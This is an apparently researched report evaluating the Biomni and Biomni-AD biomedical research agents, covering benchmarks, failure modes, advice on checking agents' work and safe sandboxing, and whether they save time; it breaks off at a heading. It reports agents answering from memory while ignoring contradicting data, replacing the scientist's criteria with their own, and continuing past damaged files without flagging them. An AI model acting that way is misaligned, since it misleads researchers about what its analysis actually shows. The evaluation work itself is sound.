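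The gains also give some idea of why Biomni did better. They imply that the simpler version, with Biomni's tools and databases, beat the coding agent on six tasks and lost to it on two. This mostly supports Leskovec's view that the environment is what sets Biomni apart. The clearest exception is the task on which the language model alone scored zero, where the simpler version got only 57% of the coding agent's score. The full version of Biomni scored about 10% higher than the coding agent and nearly twice as high as the simpler version. This task was probably the microbiome analysis. If so, being able to write code for the whole job mattered more on it than having specialised tools.

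None of the rivals was a specialist program. To find causal genes, for example, researchers already use a score from Open Targets that combines several kinds of evidence. In the test by Baichoo and colleagues, which covered 135 stretches of DNA, that score identified the accepted gene 76% of the time, and their much more elaborate agent was not clearly better. The Stanford team says it left specialised methods out of the exam-question comparison because it wanted to compare generalists. That is fair, but a laboratory with one kind of job would want to know how Biomni compares with the best program for that job.

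### How newer general agents compare

Phylo ran a newer comparison in February 2026. It tested its own product, Biomni Lab, so the results don't apply directly to Biomni-AD or to the version of Biomni described in the preprint. The rivals included general agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, models far more capable than those of early 2025.

The test was BixBench, in which agents analyse real biological datasets and answer short questions about them. Phylo thought flaws in the benchmark caused many of the wrong answers. For instance, some questions didn't specify whether "benign" samples should include those labelled "likely benign". The company and several outside experts selected 50 questions, corrected some of them, and ran the agents again.

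| Agent | All of BixBench | The 50 checked questions |
|---|---|---|
| Biomni Lab | 52.2% | 88.7% |
| Edison Analysis | 42.4% | 78.0% |
| Claude Code, with Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.5% | 65.3% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, with GPT-5.2 | 38.5% | 61.3% |

These results are better evidence than the 402% figure that a specialised biology agent can beat general AI, because the general agents were strong and could run code themselves. The scores on the full benchmark deserve more weight than those on the 50 questions Phylo selected and edited, since Phylo didn't write the original questions. On those 50, Phylo's lead over Claude Code grew from about 13 percentage points to 23. That may be because the corrected questions measure ability more accurately, but Phylo was also deciding which questions were fair while selling one of the agents being tested.

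Phylo published its list of changes, so others can check them. It didn't name the language model inside Biomni Lab in its post, so it's hard to separate the effect of a better model from that of better tools. Both general agents can now use stronger models.

### Cloning designs, and one laboratory check

Molecular cloning means inserting a piece of DNA into a carrier, usually a small ring of DNA called a plasmid, so that cells will copy it. Biologists do this routinely, often as the first step in studying what a gene does. A mistake in the design may not show up until the experiment fails days later.

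The Stanford team gave realistic cloning tasks to Biomni, Claude 3.7 Sonnet on its own, a trainee with a master's-level background, and a postdoctoral researcher with more than five years' experience. Each had to produce a full plan and a map of the finished plasmid. Reviewers graded the work for accuracy and completeness without knowing its source.

According to *Biomni*, the agent's designs were about as good as the experienced researcher's, while the trainee's were often incomplete. *A Research Agent for All Biology* reports that the agent's average score was around 4.5 out of 5. The human experts could use search engines and the usual design software but not language models.

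The blinding makes this one of the more convincing tests in the preprint, but the paper describes it inconsistently. The results section lists ten jobs, one senior expert and several reviewers, while the methods section lists 20 jobs, three experts and a single reviewer. If there was only one expert, a tie could mean that Biomni is as good as specialists in general or that this specialist did worse than usual. A single reviewer would also make the result depend heavily on that person's taste, and language models are good at writing documents that look complete.

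Laurent and colleagues avoid the second problem in their newer benchmark by using software to simulate each cloning plan and check that it would produce the right DNA. This check doesn't cover everything a good reviewer would notice, but a plan that fails it can't score better by having an impressive layout.

The team also tested one of Biomni's designs in the laboratory, a plan to insert a CRISPR guide targeting the human gene B2M into a widely used plasmid. A scientist followed the plan exactly, and bacteria carrying the plasmid grew the next day. The scientist tested two colonies, and both had the correct DNA.

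This result shows that Biomni can produce a plan that works, which is more than many AI systems had done at the time, but it doesn't show how often its plans work. An agent whose plans failed half the time would still have an even chance of passing a single trial, and two colonies from the same experiment count as only one trial. In the *Science* version, the developers call the test a single demonstration, not a systematic benchmark, according to epocrates.

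### Known and new regulators in skeletal cells

The study of the developing human skeleton was closer to real discovery, because there were no known answers to score Biomni against. The scientist who ran it wanted Biomni to find regulators, genes whose products raise or lower the activity of other genes.

Biomni first looked for genes whose activity rose and fell together across thousands of cells. Genes can show this pattern because one controls the other or because something else controls both. Biomni therefore kept a link between two genes only if the DNA near the target gene contained a sequence that the regulator is known to attach to, and if that DNA was open enough in those cells for the regulator to reach it.

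The results included some relationships that biologists already knew. For instance, Biomni found that TWIST1, LMX1B and ALX4, which hold back bone formation, help control RUNX2, which promotes it. This agrees with the 2024 paper that first presented the data. The agreement suggests that the software ran correctly, but the evidence is limited because Biomni used the same data and its language model's training data may have included the paper.

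Biomni also proposed AUTS2, ZFHX3 and PBX1 as new regulators. All three seemed unexpectedly active in several kinds of skeletal cell. The caption of the preprint's diagram describes them as having "no previous association with skeletal development", but the main text calls PBX1 a well-established skeletal regulator and cites limited or indirect evidence from animals for the other two. The genes had therefore already been connected to the skeleton, although their broad activity in human skeletal cells may still be a new finding.

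The three genes are still only leads, because the scientist didn't test any of them in a laboratory. Biomni had identified between 566 and 589 regulators, and in a list that long a few will probably look surprisingly active by chance. An obvious next step would be to switch off AUTS2 in cells that are turning into bone and see whether its supposed targets change.

An Alzheimer's researcher could use the same approach to look for the genes that push microglia into a diseased state. The output would again be a list of candidates, and its value would depend on how many of them experiments confirmed. The skeletal study tested none of its candidates, so it can't be used to estimate that proportion.

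### Where the developers say it falls short

The developers are fairly frank about Biomni's limitations. *Biomni* lists clinical judgement, original experimental reasoning, inventing new methods of analysis, and "deep biological thinking and synthesis" as weaknesses. Their tests also covered only part of biomedical research. Stanford HAI repeated most of this list a year later when it announced the *Science* paper, so the developers evidently didn't think better language models had solved these problems.

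According to Refractor, the *Science* paper says that Biomni still needs clear, structured prompts for complicated jobs. This fits the skeletal study, in which the scientist supplied much of the plan. It also makes Biomni less helpful to newcomers, who may not know enough to write such prompts. Biomni still largely can't run physical experiments, though there has been some early work on connecting it to laboratory robots.

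Synthesis is the most important item on the list for Biomni-AD, because Leskovec's case for an Alzheimer's agent depends on its ability to combine many kinds of evidence. But Biomni did best on tests with narrow questions and definite answers, such as the right entry in a database. The developers did ask it to combine different kinds of data in their case studies, but nobody had a correct answer to compare with the result.

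## Where do biomedical agents go wrong, and how can a researcher tell?

Biomedical agents usually go wrong by finishing an analysis that looks complete but depends on a bad choice, such as analyzing the wrong group of patients or using a damaged file. These mistakes often produce no error message, so a researcher has to check the steps as well as the answer. None of the tests described here covers Biomni-AD. A few cover Biomni or Biomni Lab, the product Phylo sells, and the rest cover general agents that do similar work.

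### Right answers from bad analyses, and the reverse

Phylo calls the failures of biology agents "silent". In its example, an agent adjusts the data wrongly, ignores differences between laboratory batches and cites a paper that doesn't exist, but still returns a tidy chart and a ranked list of genes. These errors don't cause a crash, as errors in software often do, so a laboratory can base its plans on a bad list of genes without noticing.

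Grading only the final answer misses some failures of this kind, because an agent can be right for the wrong reason. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, measured how often this happens by altering the data. One of their questions asked which of four genes marks endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, in samples of human hamstring tendon. The answer is PECAM1, a standard marker, but they deleted it from the dataset. Claude Code, a general coding agent running Claude Opus 5.5, noticed that the gene was missing and still answered PECAM1, as "the only option left".

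In another version, they swapped PECAM1's values with those of a muscle gene, PAX7, so that the data pointed to PAX7. Biomni, running Claude Sonnet 5, gave PECAM1 as its answer for the original data, the data with PECAM1 deleted, and the data with the values swapped.

Zhang and Li asked 18 questions like this. Three Claude models in Claude Code answered 95% correctly with the data and 83% correctly without it. A stricter test also required the agent to change its answer or flag a problem when the evidence was removed, and to follow the data when the evidence pointed the other way. The Claude models scored 41% on that test. Biomni answered all 18 questions correctly but passed the stricter test on only 7. It had one attempt at each question and no access to its data lake.

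Sticking with PECAM1 is defensible, since a biologist who saw PAX7 in blood vessel cells would also suspect a labelling mistake. But the biologist would mention it, and most of the runs that kept the old answer didn't. Prior knowledge seems to be a large part of why the models kept that answer. When Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with meaningless codes on ten of the questions, the share of runs that followed the reversed data rose from 58% to 93%. An Alzheimer's researcher has the same problem when an agent reports that APOE matters, because a language model could produce that answer without opening the data file.

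The opposite error is to mark a sound analysis wrong. Suppose one biologist counts a gene as changed if its activity at least doubles, and another requires only a 1.5-fold increase. Both choices are defensible, but they produce lists of different lengths, and an answer key contains only one of them. OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* gives this as a reason for using simulated data, where the developers know the truth and can make sure reasonable choices pass.

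Sometimes a benchmark's answer key is wrong. When Phylo reviewed BixBench, it found reference answers that came from running DESeq2 on data that had already been adjusted. DESeq2 is designed for raw counts, so an agent that did the analysis correctly would have been marked wrong.

### BiomniBench grades the steps

*BiomniBench*, released in May 2026, is an attempt to address both problems through process-level evaluation, which grades the steps an agent took as well as its final answer. It comes from the people behind Biomni, including Kexin Huang and Leskovec, and Phylo hosts the data.

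The first release has 100 data-analysis tasks of 17 types. The team derived the types from 32,014 user queries on the Biomni platform, according to an online catalogue's entry on *Biomni*. The team drew the tasks from published papers and wrote each with one of the paper's authors or another expert in the field.

One example task in Phylo's documentation concerns breast tumours already treated with hormone therapy. The agent gets three files and has to find out whether mutations in the gene ESR1 tend to occur in the same tumours as changes in a certain signalling pathway, or in different ones. Guessing would give the right answer half the time, so the agent must also document which tumours it included, what it counted as a change and which statistical test it used. A grader could then see whether the agent had failed to exclude untreated tumours, even if it reached the right conclusion.

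The graders use a rubric, or marking guide, written for each task. Phylo's February 2026 description of the project lists five things they look at:

| What the grader checks | Example of a good step |
|---|---|
| Data handling | Keeps one row per patient and the right time point |
| Choice of method | Uses a survival analysis for survival data |
| Statistics | Corrects for the number of tests |
| Sources | Cites peer-reviewed papers or established databases |
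| Reasoning | Doesn't present a correlation as a cause |

A language model grades the agents' work in BiomniBench. *BIABench* (2026), a benchmark for analysing microscope images, describes this judge as validated but notes that the whole score depends on it. Rubrics can also penalise valid choices. If a rubric expects one survival analysis method, an agent that uses another good one may lose points for that step, though it can still earn the rest.

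Phylo published early scores on 15 tasks in February, with two groups of human scientists for comparison:

| Agent or group | Score |
|---|---|
| Senior scientists at large drug companies | 68.5 |
| Biomni Lab | 65.0 |
| Edison Analysis | 52.7 |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, with GPT-5.2 | 51.4 |
| Junior scientists, with about three years' experience | 48.5 |
| Claude Code, with Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.8 |

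Phylo wrote the test and sells the agent that did best on it, and the test has only 15 tasks. The near-tie with senior scientists therefore needs independent confirmation.

According to the catalogue, the best published result by the time of the May paper was 73.3 out of 100, from Claude Code running Opus 4.7. Claude Code scored 47.8 in February, but on a different set of tasks, so the difference doesn't measure how much the agent improved.

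In the paper, the best commercial models and the open ones scored within a few points of each other. The harness, which is the software that controls how a language model calls tools, keeps track of its work and recovers from errors, made more difference than moving from one generation of a model to the next. The agents were good at citing real sources but consistently weaker at choosing methods, interpreting the biology and reasoning scientifically. A reader who judges an agent's analysis by its references may therefore overrate it.

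### What outside groups found

*BioAgent Bench* (Fa, Čuljak and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on ten common tasks, including a comparison of mouse models of Alzheimer's. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 100% of the required steps, three other commercial models completed more than 90%, and the best open model completed 82.5%. The grader gave more weight to evidence that a step had happened than to whether the numbers were right, so these figures measure completion more than correctness.

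The team then made the jobs harder in three ways, with one run of each job per change:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Damaged input files | The agent missed the damage in 3 of 10 jobs |
| Decoy files that it should ignore | It used them in 2 of 10 jobs |
| Prompts padded with related but unnecessary text | Completion fell by an average of 28 percentage points |

Results for long prompts varied widely around the average. Completion fell by 100 points on three jobs, didn't change on three others, and rose by 75 points on one. With a single run of each, some of this variation is probably luck.

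The agent missed the damage in some jobs, including the mouse study, where it went on comparing gene activity although the numbers were obviously wrong. In several other jobs, it noticed and reported the damage but kept going.

Fa and colleagues also repeated the undamaged jobs, mostly four times each, with GPT-5.2 in OpenAI's Codex. They compared the results using the Jaccard index, which is the number of items two lists share divided by the number of different items across both. The average was 0.43, which for two lists of 100 genes would mean about 60 in common. For the Alzheimer's job the index was 0.16, which would mean about 28 in common. A scientist who ran that analysis only once could not tell how much of the result a second run would reproduce.

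Newer models still struggle to carry out the analysis for a whole study. In *BixBench3*, Koch, Wassie and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models the raw data from 20 published studies and told them which methods to use. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reproduced 48% of the requested results closely enough to keep their biological meaning. The models' average score was 0.36 on studies with less than 100 gigabytes of data and 0.10 on larger ones. Neuroscience was among their weakest fields, which isn't encouraging for Alzheimer's research, although 20 studies across nine fields are too few to judge any one field well. The team works at Edison Scientific, which makes Edison Analysis, a rival of Biomni Lab.

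In *OmicsBench*, Shaked and Nagisetty (2026) give the most useful account of what goes wrong. They split 97 analyses into 662 smaller requests and put them to 12 models one at a time, as a scientist would in conversation. The best average score was 0.57 out of 1. Every model did worse after its first request and on requests that depended on its own earlier answers.

They then sorted the failures by cause. Fewer than half fell into a recognisable group. Among those, the most common fault was giving more than the scientist asked for, such as the top ten genes for every group of cells whether or not those genes qualified. The next most common was replacing the scientist's criterion with the agent's own, for instance by testing a list of candidate genes the agent had written itself instead of every gene in the dataset. Most models rarely wrote the answer from memory, but this accounted for half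 of Grok 4.3's failures in the recognisable groups.

Other recent scores are no higher. In *scBench-Long* (2026), where agents have to draw a study's main conclusion from single-cell data, the best combination of model and harness passed 16 of 63 runs. In *SciWorkBench* (November 2026), Claude Code and Codex both scored about 41 in biology.

Other tests use smaller tasks than a whole study. LABBench2, the harder successor to LAB-Bench, tests single skills, such as finding a fact in a database, so a good score wouldn't show that a model can combine them. OpenAI's *LifeSciBench* is closer to office work. Its tasks include images, sequence files and molecular structures, and some requests are deliberately vague, as real ones often are. A model passes a task if it earns 70% of the marks, according to *Introducing LifeSciBench*, so an answer with a serious mistake can still pass if it loses no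 more than 30%.

### Does a specialised agent still beat a general one?

Biomni's original lead over a general coding agent dates from early 2025. General agents now have much better models, so a laboratory might reasonably ask whether it still needs a biology agent.

The best evidence that the software around a model, or harness, affects performance comes from tests that change the harness and keep the model the same. In DrugDiscoveryBench, which Phylo developed with Scale Labs, changing the harness raised GPT-5.5's score from 40.6% to 51.6% and that of an open model, GLM 5.2, from 24.4% to 37.8%. Phylo attributes such gains to easier access to biological tools and databases. It also cites work at Anthropic in which a reliable tool for querying biological data raised accuracy above 90% and made the choice of model much less important. Phylo has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but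 the comparison is fair.

However, a general agent has the top published score on BiomniBench, a test made by Biomni's own developers. Zhang and Li also kept the model the same, running both Biomni and Claude Code on Claude Sonnet 5. Both agents answered every question correctly. Biomni passed the stricter test on 7 of the 18 questions, while Claude Code averaged between 5 and 6, a gap that one or two lucky answers could produce. But Biomni ran without the data lake and databases that are supposed to be its advantage, and the questions came with all the data needed to answer them.

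BioML-bench tests a different skill, building a machine-learning model for a biomedical problem, such as predicting how a mutation will affect a protein. It ranks each agent's models against ones that human experts built. *Agentomics*, which introduces an agent of the same name, reports these average placings, where higher is better and 100 would be the top of the leaderboard:

| Agent | Protein engineering | Drug discovery | Runs that produced a result |
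|---|---|---|---|
| Agentomics | 75.9 | 34.3 | 100% |
| AIDE | 36.0 | 31.1 | 75% and 81% |
| Biomni | 29.9 | 32.6 | 100% |
| STELLA | 15.4 | 12.3 | 88% and 92% |
| MLAgentBench | 13.5 | 22.5 | 100% |

AIDE is a general machine-learning agent with no special knowledge of biology. Biomni placed about as high, given standard errors of around 10 points, and was more dependable because it always produced a result. But both placed well below the middle of the human leaderboard, and an agent designed for building models easily beat them at protein engineering.

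The results are fairly consistent with the idea that a biology agent's advantage comes mainly from its tools and data. If so, a specialised agent should help most when a question depends on a database that is hard to query, and least when the scientist supplies a clean table to analyse. A general agent could also catch up by connecting to the same tools. Biomni-AD's curated Alzheimer's data would be much harder for a rival to copy than its software, but nobody has published a test of Biomni-AD against a general agent with the same data.

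### A case to review: temperature after meals

A reviewer can see the main problem with one of the case studies in the preprint *Biomni* without reading any code. Biomni wrote and ran a ten-step analysis of 458 files from wearable sensors. It reported that people's temperature rose by an average of 2.19 °C after meals, with a maximum rise of 15.56 °C.

The maximum can't be a change in core body temperature. A person who started at 37 °C would reach almost 53 °C, which nobody could survive. The average is hard to believe too, since it would give a healthy person a fever of about 39 °C after an ordinary lunch. The heat from digestion normally changes core temperature by only a fraction of a degree.

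The sensors may have measured skin temperature, which changes with the room, clothing and exercise. They may also have come off. A device lying on a table at 18 °C would record a rise of about 15 °C when put back on the wrist. A reviewer should plot the raw readings around that meal. If the temperature jumps within a minute or two, the cause is probably the device.

The units are also worth checking, because a rise of 28 °F (28 ÷ 1.8) and an actual temperature of 60 °F both convert to 15.56 °C. A program could therefore have reported a temperature instead of a change. This may be a coincidence, since about one in every 56 values with two decimal places matches a whole number of Fahrenheit degrees. Someone with the original files could find out in a few minutes.

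The average could also come from the way the code defines a rise. The code might subtract one reading taken before the meal from the highest of the next 12. The highest of 12 readings is nearly always above average, whether or not anyone has eaten. If the readings vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1 °C, this method will find an average "rise" of about 1.6 °C even if meals have no effect. To check, a researcher can run the same calculation at random times when nobody had a meal and see whether the rise is just as big, which would mean food isn't the cause.

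Anyone citing these figures should first check them against the *Science* version, because authors often correct or drop results during peer review.

The same case study reports a weekly pattern in sleep, based on 227 nights of data from ten people. That is only about 32 nights for each day of the week, or about three per person. There are 21 pairs of days to compare. If the day of the week made no difference and the agent tested every pair at the usual 5% threshold, there would be about one false positive on average (21 × 5% = 1.05). Across five measures of sleep, such as duration and time spent awake, there would be about five. If a report mentions only the most striking difference, readers can mistake a chance result for a real one.

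The nights aren't independent either. One person who contributed 50 nights and works late every Friday could create a pattern that the other nine people don't share.

A simple test addresses much of this. The agent shuffles the weekday labels among each person's nights, finds the biggest gap between any two days, and repeats this 1,000 times. If 200 of the shuffled versions have a gap at least as large as the real one, chance could easily explain the pattern. If only five do, the pattern is worth testing in new people, with the two days named in advance. Until someone repeats the finding, it applies only to the original ten people.

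### How to check an agent's work

Biomni's developers expect scientists to do this kind of review. Stanford University says the agent's outputs "demand human experience and reasoning", and epocrates reports a similar warning from the *Science* paper. Phylo reports, for example, that agents in its BixBench tests confused genes that had become more active with genes that had become less active, which would make a possible drug target look like something a drug should leave alone.

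**The plan.** Mistakes are easiest to fix before the agent has run anything. Biomni-AD asks scientists to approve its plan, but approval does little good if the plan is vague. "Compare patients with controls" leaves the agent to choose who counts as a patient. A better plan names the diagnosis, the age range, the cut-off for each filter and the number of results wanted, because agents in OmicsBench most often replaced those choices with their own. The scientist can later search the code for the same numbers. It also makes sense to leave unnecessary background out of the request, given how padded prompts affected agents in BioAgent Bench.

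The agent should list every file its code opened. In one of the decoy tests, the agent loaded every file whose name had a certain ending, including data on an organism unrelated to the question. In the other, it used a virus database to study bacteria. A list of the files would make either mistake obvious.

The agent should also print a table with the number of people, the missing values, the units, and the lowest and highest value of each variable. A maximum rise of 15.56 °C would stand out there. The researcher should instruct the agent to stop if something looks impossible, because the agent in BioAgent Bench sometimes detected a damaged file but continued.

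A colleague should be able to run the code from the beginning in a clean folder and get the same numbers as the report. Any list of genes typed directly into it is suspect, because the list may have come from the model's memory.

Scientists can also use Zhang and Li's method as an everyday check. They swap the labels "patient" and "control" on a copy of the data and ask the agent to repeat the analysis in a new session. A gene that was more active in patients should now appear less active in them. If the agent gives the same answer, the answer didn't come from the data. For a question about famous genes, scientists can replace the names with codes and see whether the agent still picks the same genes.

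It also helps to let the agent answer "the provided data are insufficient". When Zhang and Li removed the evidence, Claude Code was less than half as likely to get credit for the original answer if it had this option. Adding the option did not change its accuracy on intact data. For an important result, the scientist should run the whole analysis three or four times and keep only the findings that appear every time.

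To check the statistics, the reviewer should ask how many tests the agent ran, including the ones it left out of the report, and what it counted as one observation. The company LatchBio, which tests agents on single-cell data, reports in *scBench Updates* that a common error is to treat cells as if they were separate people.

Suppose a study has 5,000 brain cells from each of 12 donors, six with Alzheimer's and six without. An agent that treats the cells as 60,000 independent observations will find tiny differences "highly significant". But cells from one brain resemble each other, because they share the donor's genes, age and cause of death. If just 10% of the variation in a gene's activity is between donors, the 60,000 cells carry about as much information as 120 independent ones (60,000 ÷ (1 + 4,999 × 0.1) ≈ 120). The usual solution is to combine the data from each donor's cells and then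 compare six people with six people. Many of the genes will probably no longer be significant.

Someone has to open the cited papers and check whether each one supports the sentence it is attached to. This matters more than checking that the papers exist, because BiomniBench's results suggest that most of them will. The agent may cite a study of mice for a claim about people, or a study that found a correlation for a claim about a cause. If time is short, the reviewer should start with the citations behind the hypothesis the laboratory intends to test.

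A second AI can help with all of this, but it needs the right instructions. Zhang and Li asked language models to grade runs in which the evidence pointed away from the original answer. Given the original answer key, the graders nearly always rated agents that matched it above agents that followed the data. When Zhang and Li told the graders that matching the key wasn't enough and that they should judge whether the data supported the answer, one rated the run that followed the data higher 83% of the time and the other 73%. A scientist who asks an AI for a review should therefore not tell it which result to expect.

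**Running the code safely.** Open-source Biomni runs the model's code with full system privileges, so it should be kept in a container or virtual machine (a sealed-off part of a computer) with no passwords or unrelated files inside. The agent should work on a copy of the data and have read-only access to the original, so that a bad command can destroy only the copy.

Shaked and Nagisetty cut off internet access completely, which is the safest choice for sensitive records, but Biomni would then lose its online databases and any language model that runs on a company's servers. Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, limits connections in its own biology benchmark to the scientific software libraries and databases that the tasks need. A laboratory could do the same for Biomni if it also allowed connections to the language model. The laboratory would still need to control what the code prints,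 because that text goes to the model.

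## Has it saved time or led to Alzheimer's findings?

Biomni, the general-purpose agent, has probably saved some scientists a lot of time on data analysis, but nobody seems to have measured how much in a controlled comparison. Biomni-AD, the Alzheimer's version, has less evidence behind it. Its developers say it does months of work in minutes and has already found promising signals, but as of December 2026 they don't appear to have published the timings or the signals.

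### Months of work in minutes?

Mount Sinai announced that Biomni-AD can finish "months of manual data wrangling" in minutes, but did not name a task on which it had done so. The promise on Biomni's start page, which Refractor quotes, is to do in minutes what normally takes weeks, rather than months.

Four more specific examples are public, and three of them are about Biomni:

| Job | Agent | Agent's time | Human time | Source of the human time |
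|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing over 450 files from wearable sensors | Biomni | 40 minutes | 60 hours or more | Leskovec's estimate |
| Finding regulators in skeletal cells | Biomni | Just over 5 hours | Not given | None |
| Designing cloning experiments | Biomni | "A fraction" of the expert's time | No figure in the preprint's main text | An expert did the same tasks |
| Labelling cells in a very large dataset | Biomni-AD | Not given | Several months for a team | Kexin Huang's description |

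Only the first comparison includes figures for both sides. Sixty hours is an impressive 90 times as long as 40 minutes, but it is a week and a half of full-time work, not months. The 60 hours is also an estimate by a co-founder of the company that sells Biomni Lab. Accounts of the task differ too. In Stanford University's version, the user asked for "interesting and plausible hypotheses" and the files included records of food intake. In the preprint *Biomni*, the researcher asked about patterns in body heat, and the agent had to infer meals from spikes in blood sugar. The 40 minutes may therefore come from a different run than the one in the preprint.

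The 40 minutes doesn't include checking, which this job badly needed, since the preprint's version reported a temperature rise of 15.56 °C after a meal. If a scientist spent ten hours reading the code, plotting the strange readings and rerunning the analysis, the job would take 10 hours and 40 minutes. The speed-up would fall from 90 times to less than six, which would still be a big saving. A human analyst's work needs checking too, although someone who had spent 60 hours with the files would probably have noticed a problem like this.

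The preprint doesn't report how long the scientist spent writing the instructions for the skeletal-cell run. It also doesn't estimate how long a person would have needed for the analysis, stating only that such work typically requires "extensive bioinformatics support".

Kexin Huang told Dementia Researcher that labelling the cells in a very large dataset can take a team several months, but he didn't say how long Biomni-AD takes to do it. Most datasets are smaller. He also said the agent isn't fully accurate on every task, so people still have to review its answers.

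The cloning test is the closest to a fair comparison, because an experienced researcher did the same tasks as Biomni. The *Science* version of the paper seems to extend this result. 张 (2026), in *通用生物医学AI智能体可自主执行科研任务，其表现接近人类专家*, reported for China's *Science and Technology Daily* that Biomni matched experts' accuracy in clearly less time. But this compares the agent with a person. To find out whether Biomni saves time, a laboratory would need to compare a person who has the agent with one who doesn't, and include the time the first person spends writing the request, answering the agent's questions and checking its work.

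Published speed-ups for other agents need the same care. Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025) reviewed many of them in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* They list a speed-up of 150 to 300 times for an agent called BioResearcher, which took about 8 hours on computer-based projects that traditionally take 7 to 14 weeks. That range matches the arithmetic if every hour of the week counts, including nights and weekends, and it is the relevant one for somebody waiting for the result. With 40-hour working weeks, the speed-up is 35 to 70 times, which is the relevant range for salary costs.

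### What a controlled comparison might find

A good test of whether Biomni-AD saves time would give two groups of researchers the same Alzheimer's questions and data, and let only one group use Biomni-AD. It would measure how long each group took to reach an answer that it had checked and that outside experts accepted. There doesn't seem to be a study like this of Biomni or Biomni-AD.

The nearest evidence comes from programming. The article *Does AI speed up research?* describes a 2025 study for which the research group METR recruited experienced software developers to work on their own projects. They took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them about 20% faster. Scientists who say that Biomni saves them time could be making the same mistake.

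AI has improved a lot since then. In the follow-up study, more of the developers dropped out because they didn't want to work without AI. If those who gained the most were the most likely to leave, the study would underestimate the benefit.

Unlike those developers, many biologists who use Biomni can't program. Without it, they may wait three months for a colleague with the right skills to do an analysis that the agent runs in 40 minutes, or the analysis may never get done, so hours saved are a poor measure of how much the agent helps them.

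*AI won't fix a broken system* (Requarth, 2026) discusses an analysis of 41 million papers in which scientists who adopted AI tools published three times as many papers as others. Studies like this can't show whether AI is the cause, because ambitious scientists may be quicker to try new tools. The range of topics studied also shrank, which would be bad for Alzheimer's research. An agent works best where data are plentiful, so it could lead many laboratories to the same few well-studied genes.

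### Why faster analysis need not mean faster treatment

Analysis is only one part of developing a treatment. A formula from computing, known as Amdahl's law, gives the effect on the whole project:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the total time that the tool affects, and s is how many times faster that part gets. Suppose analysis takes up 10% of a project and becomes 100 times faster. The overall speed-up is 1/(0.9 + 0.001), or about 1.11, so a ten-year project would take about nine years. Even if the analysis took no time, the project would finish only slightly sooner, because the other 90% would take as long as before.

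The formula also shows when the time spent on checking matters:

| Share of project spent on analysis | Overall speed-up if analysis is 5 times faster | Overall speed-up if analysis is 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.09 | 1.11 |
| 50% | 1.67 | 1.98 |
| 90% | 3.57 | 9.17 |

Biomni-AD could transform some people's work while barely changing the date of the next Alzheimer's drug. If analysis takes up only 10% of a drug project, the project's total length hardly changes when careful review cuts the speed-up from 100 times to five. That cut matters much more to a student whose whole thesis is a reanalysis of existing data.

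Hebenstreit and colleagues, whose paper *Scientific Reports* published in January 2026, use a similar formula, with an extra term for time that nothing can compress:

total time = compressible time / speed-up + non-compressible time

Their example is a 36-month project with 24 months of mental work and 12 months in the laboratory. Three of the laboratory months are spent waiting for biological processes, such as cell growth.

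| Scenario | Length of project |
|---|---|
| No AI | 36 months |
| Mental work 2 times faster | 24 months |
| Mental and laboratory work 2 times faster | 19.5 months |
| Mental work 100 times faster | 12.2 months |
| Mental work 100 times faster, laboratory work 25 times faster | 3.6 months |

Hebenstreit and colleagues think a speed-up of about 2 times is realistic with 2025 AI. The last two rows describe a possible future, based on the best results reported for particular tasks. In the last row, waiting for biological processes takes up 3 of the 3.6 months, so better AI could save little more time.

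Their "mental work" covers everything except experiments, from reading the literature to publishing the paper. An agent that analyses data speeds up only some of this work. Ethics approval takes an average of 50 to 138 days, depending on the study. Peer review took 17 weeks in one study, though reviewers spend only about six hours on each review in a round. Most of that time is waiting, which journals could in principle shorten enormously, but faster analysis doesn't reduce it.

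They also surveyed eight senior biomedical researchers about projects those researchers had led, which had taken six years on average. Nearly all thought the 100-fold and 25-fold figures were too optimistic for coming up with hypotheses and for designing and running experiments. They found large gains more believable for paperwork such as ethics approval and writing up the results. One pointed out that taking blood from 200 people takes a certain amount of time. All eight expected the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools to limit the gains at least moderately. The sample is small, and people who have spent years on a task may be slow to believe that a machine could do it in days. But MedUni Vienna's *Potential and limitations of AI in biomedical research* quotes the study's leader, Matthias Samwald, as saying, similarly, that the benefits depend on changes in how scientists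 collaborate, publish and train their successors.

Alzheimer's is a particularly hard case because it progresses slowly. The main trials of the newest amyloid-clearing drugs lasted about 18 months per patient, because it takes roughly that long to see whether one group is declining more slowly than another. Prevention trials in healthy people last much longer.

Laboratory testing also limits how useful quick ideas are. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrasts biomedicine with mathematics, where a computer can often check an AI's proposed solution immediately. Biomedical tests are slow and expensive, and their results are often only partly informative. Laboratories have confirmed predictions from several AI systems, but Zitnik describes the full cycle, in which results lead to a revised hypothesis and another experiment, as "still often anecdotal".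 A laboratory that can test 20 genes a year and already has 100 on its list gains nothing from getting another 100 in an afternoon, unless the new ones are better.

### Better targets could matter more than speed

The best reply to the argument from Amdahl's law is that an agent might steer scientists away from a project that was going to fail. The law only describes how much faster the same project would get.

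According to WashU, more than 99% of Alzheimer's drug candidates fail in clinical trials. If companies started trials of ten candidates a year and 1% succeeded, there would be one success every ten years on average. If better choices of target raised the success rate to 2%, there would be one every five years, even if analyses, experiments and trials took as long as before. Choosing targets slightly better could therefore do far more good than making analysis 100 times faster.

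Drug Target Review suggests that AI may reduce failures by improving the biological ideas behind a drug programme as well as by finding targets sooner. The suggestion appears in its coverage of the special journal issue that Gates Ventures and the AD Data Initiative commissioned.

Some evidence suggests that existing data contain useful clues about which drugs will fail. Stanford's *The Virtual Biotech* describes a team of AI agents that analysed 55,984 clinical trials. The analysis found a link between how specific a drug's target is to certain cell types and both how far the drug gets in trials and how often it causes harmful effects. This makes sense, because a drug that acts on a molecule found throughout the body can cause harm in more places. But the analysis covered only past trials, so it doesn't show that a company using the same clue today would have more success. The developers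 describe the system's output as hypotheses that need testing.

Nobody has shown that Biomni-AD chooses better targets than experts do. Final proof would take many years, because it depends on clinical trials. An earlier sign would be if its suggestions held up in laboratory tests more often than the experts' suggestions did.

### What has Biomni-AD found?

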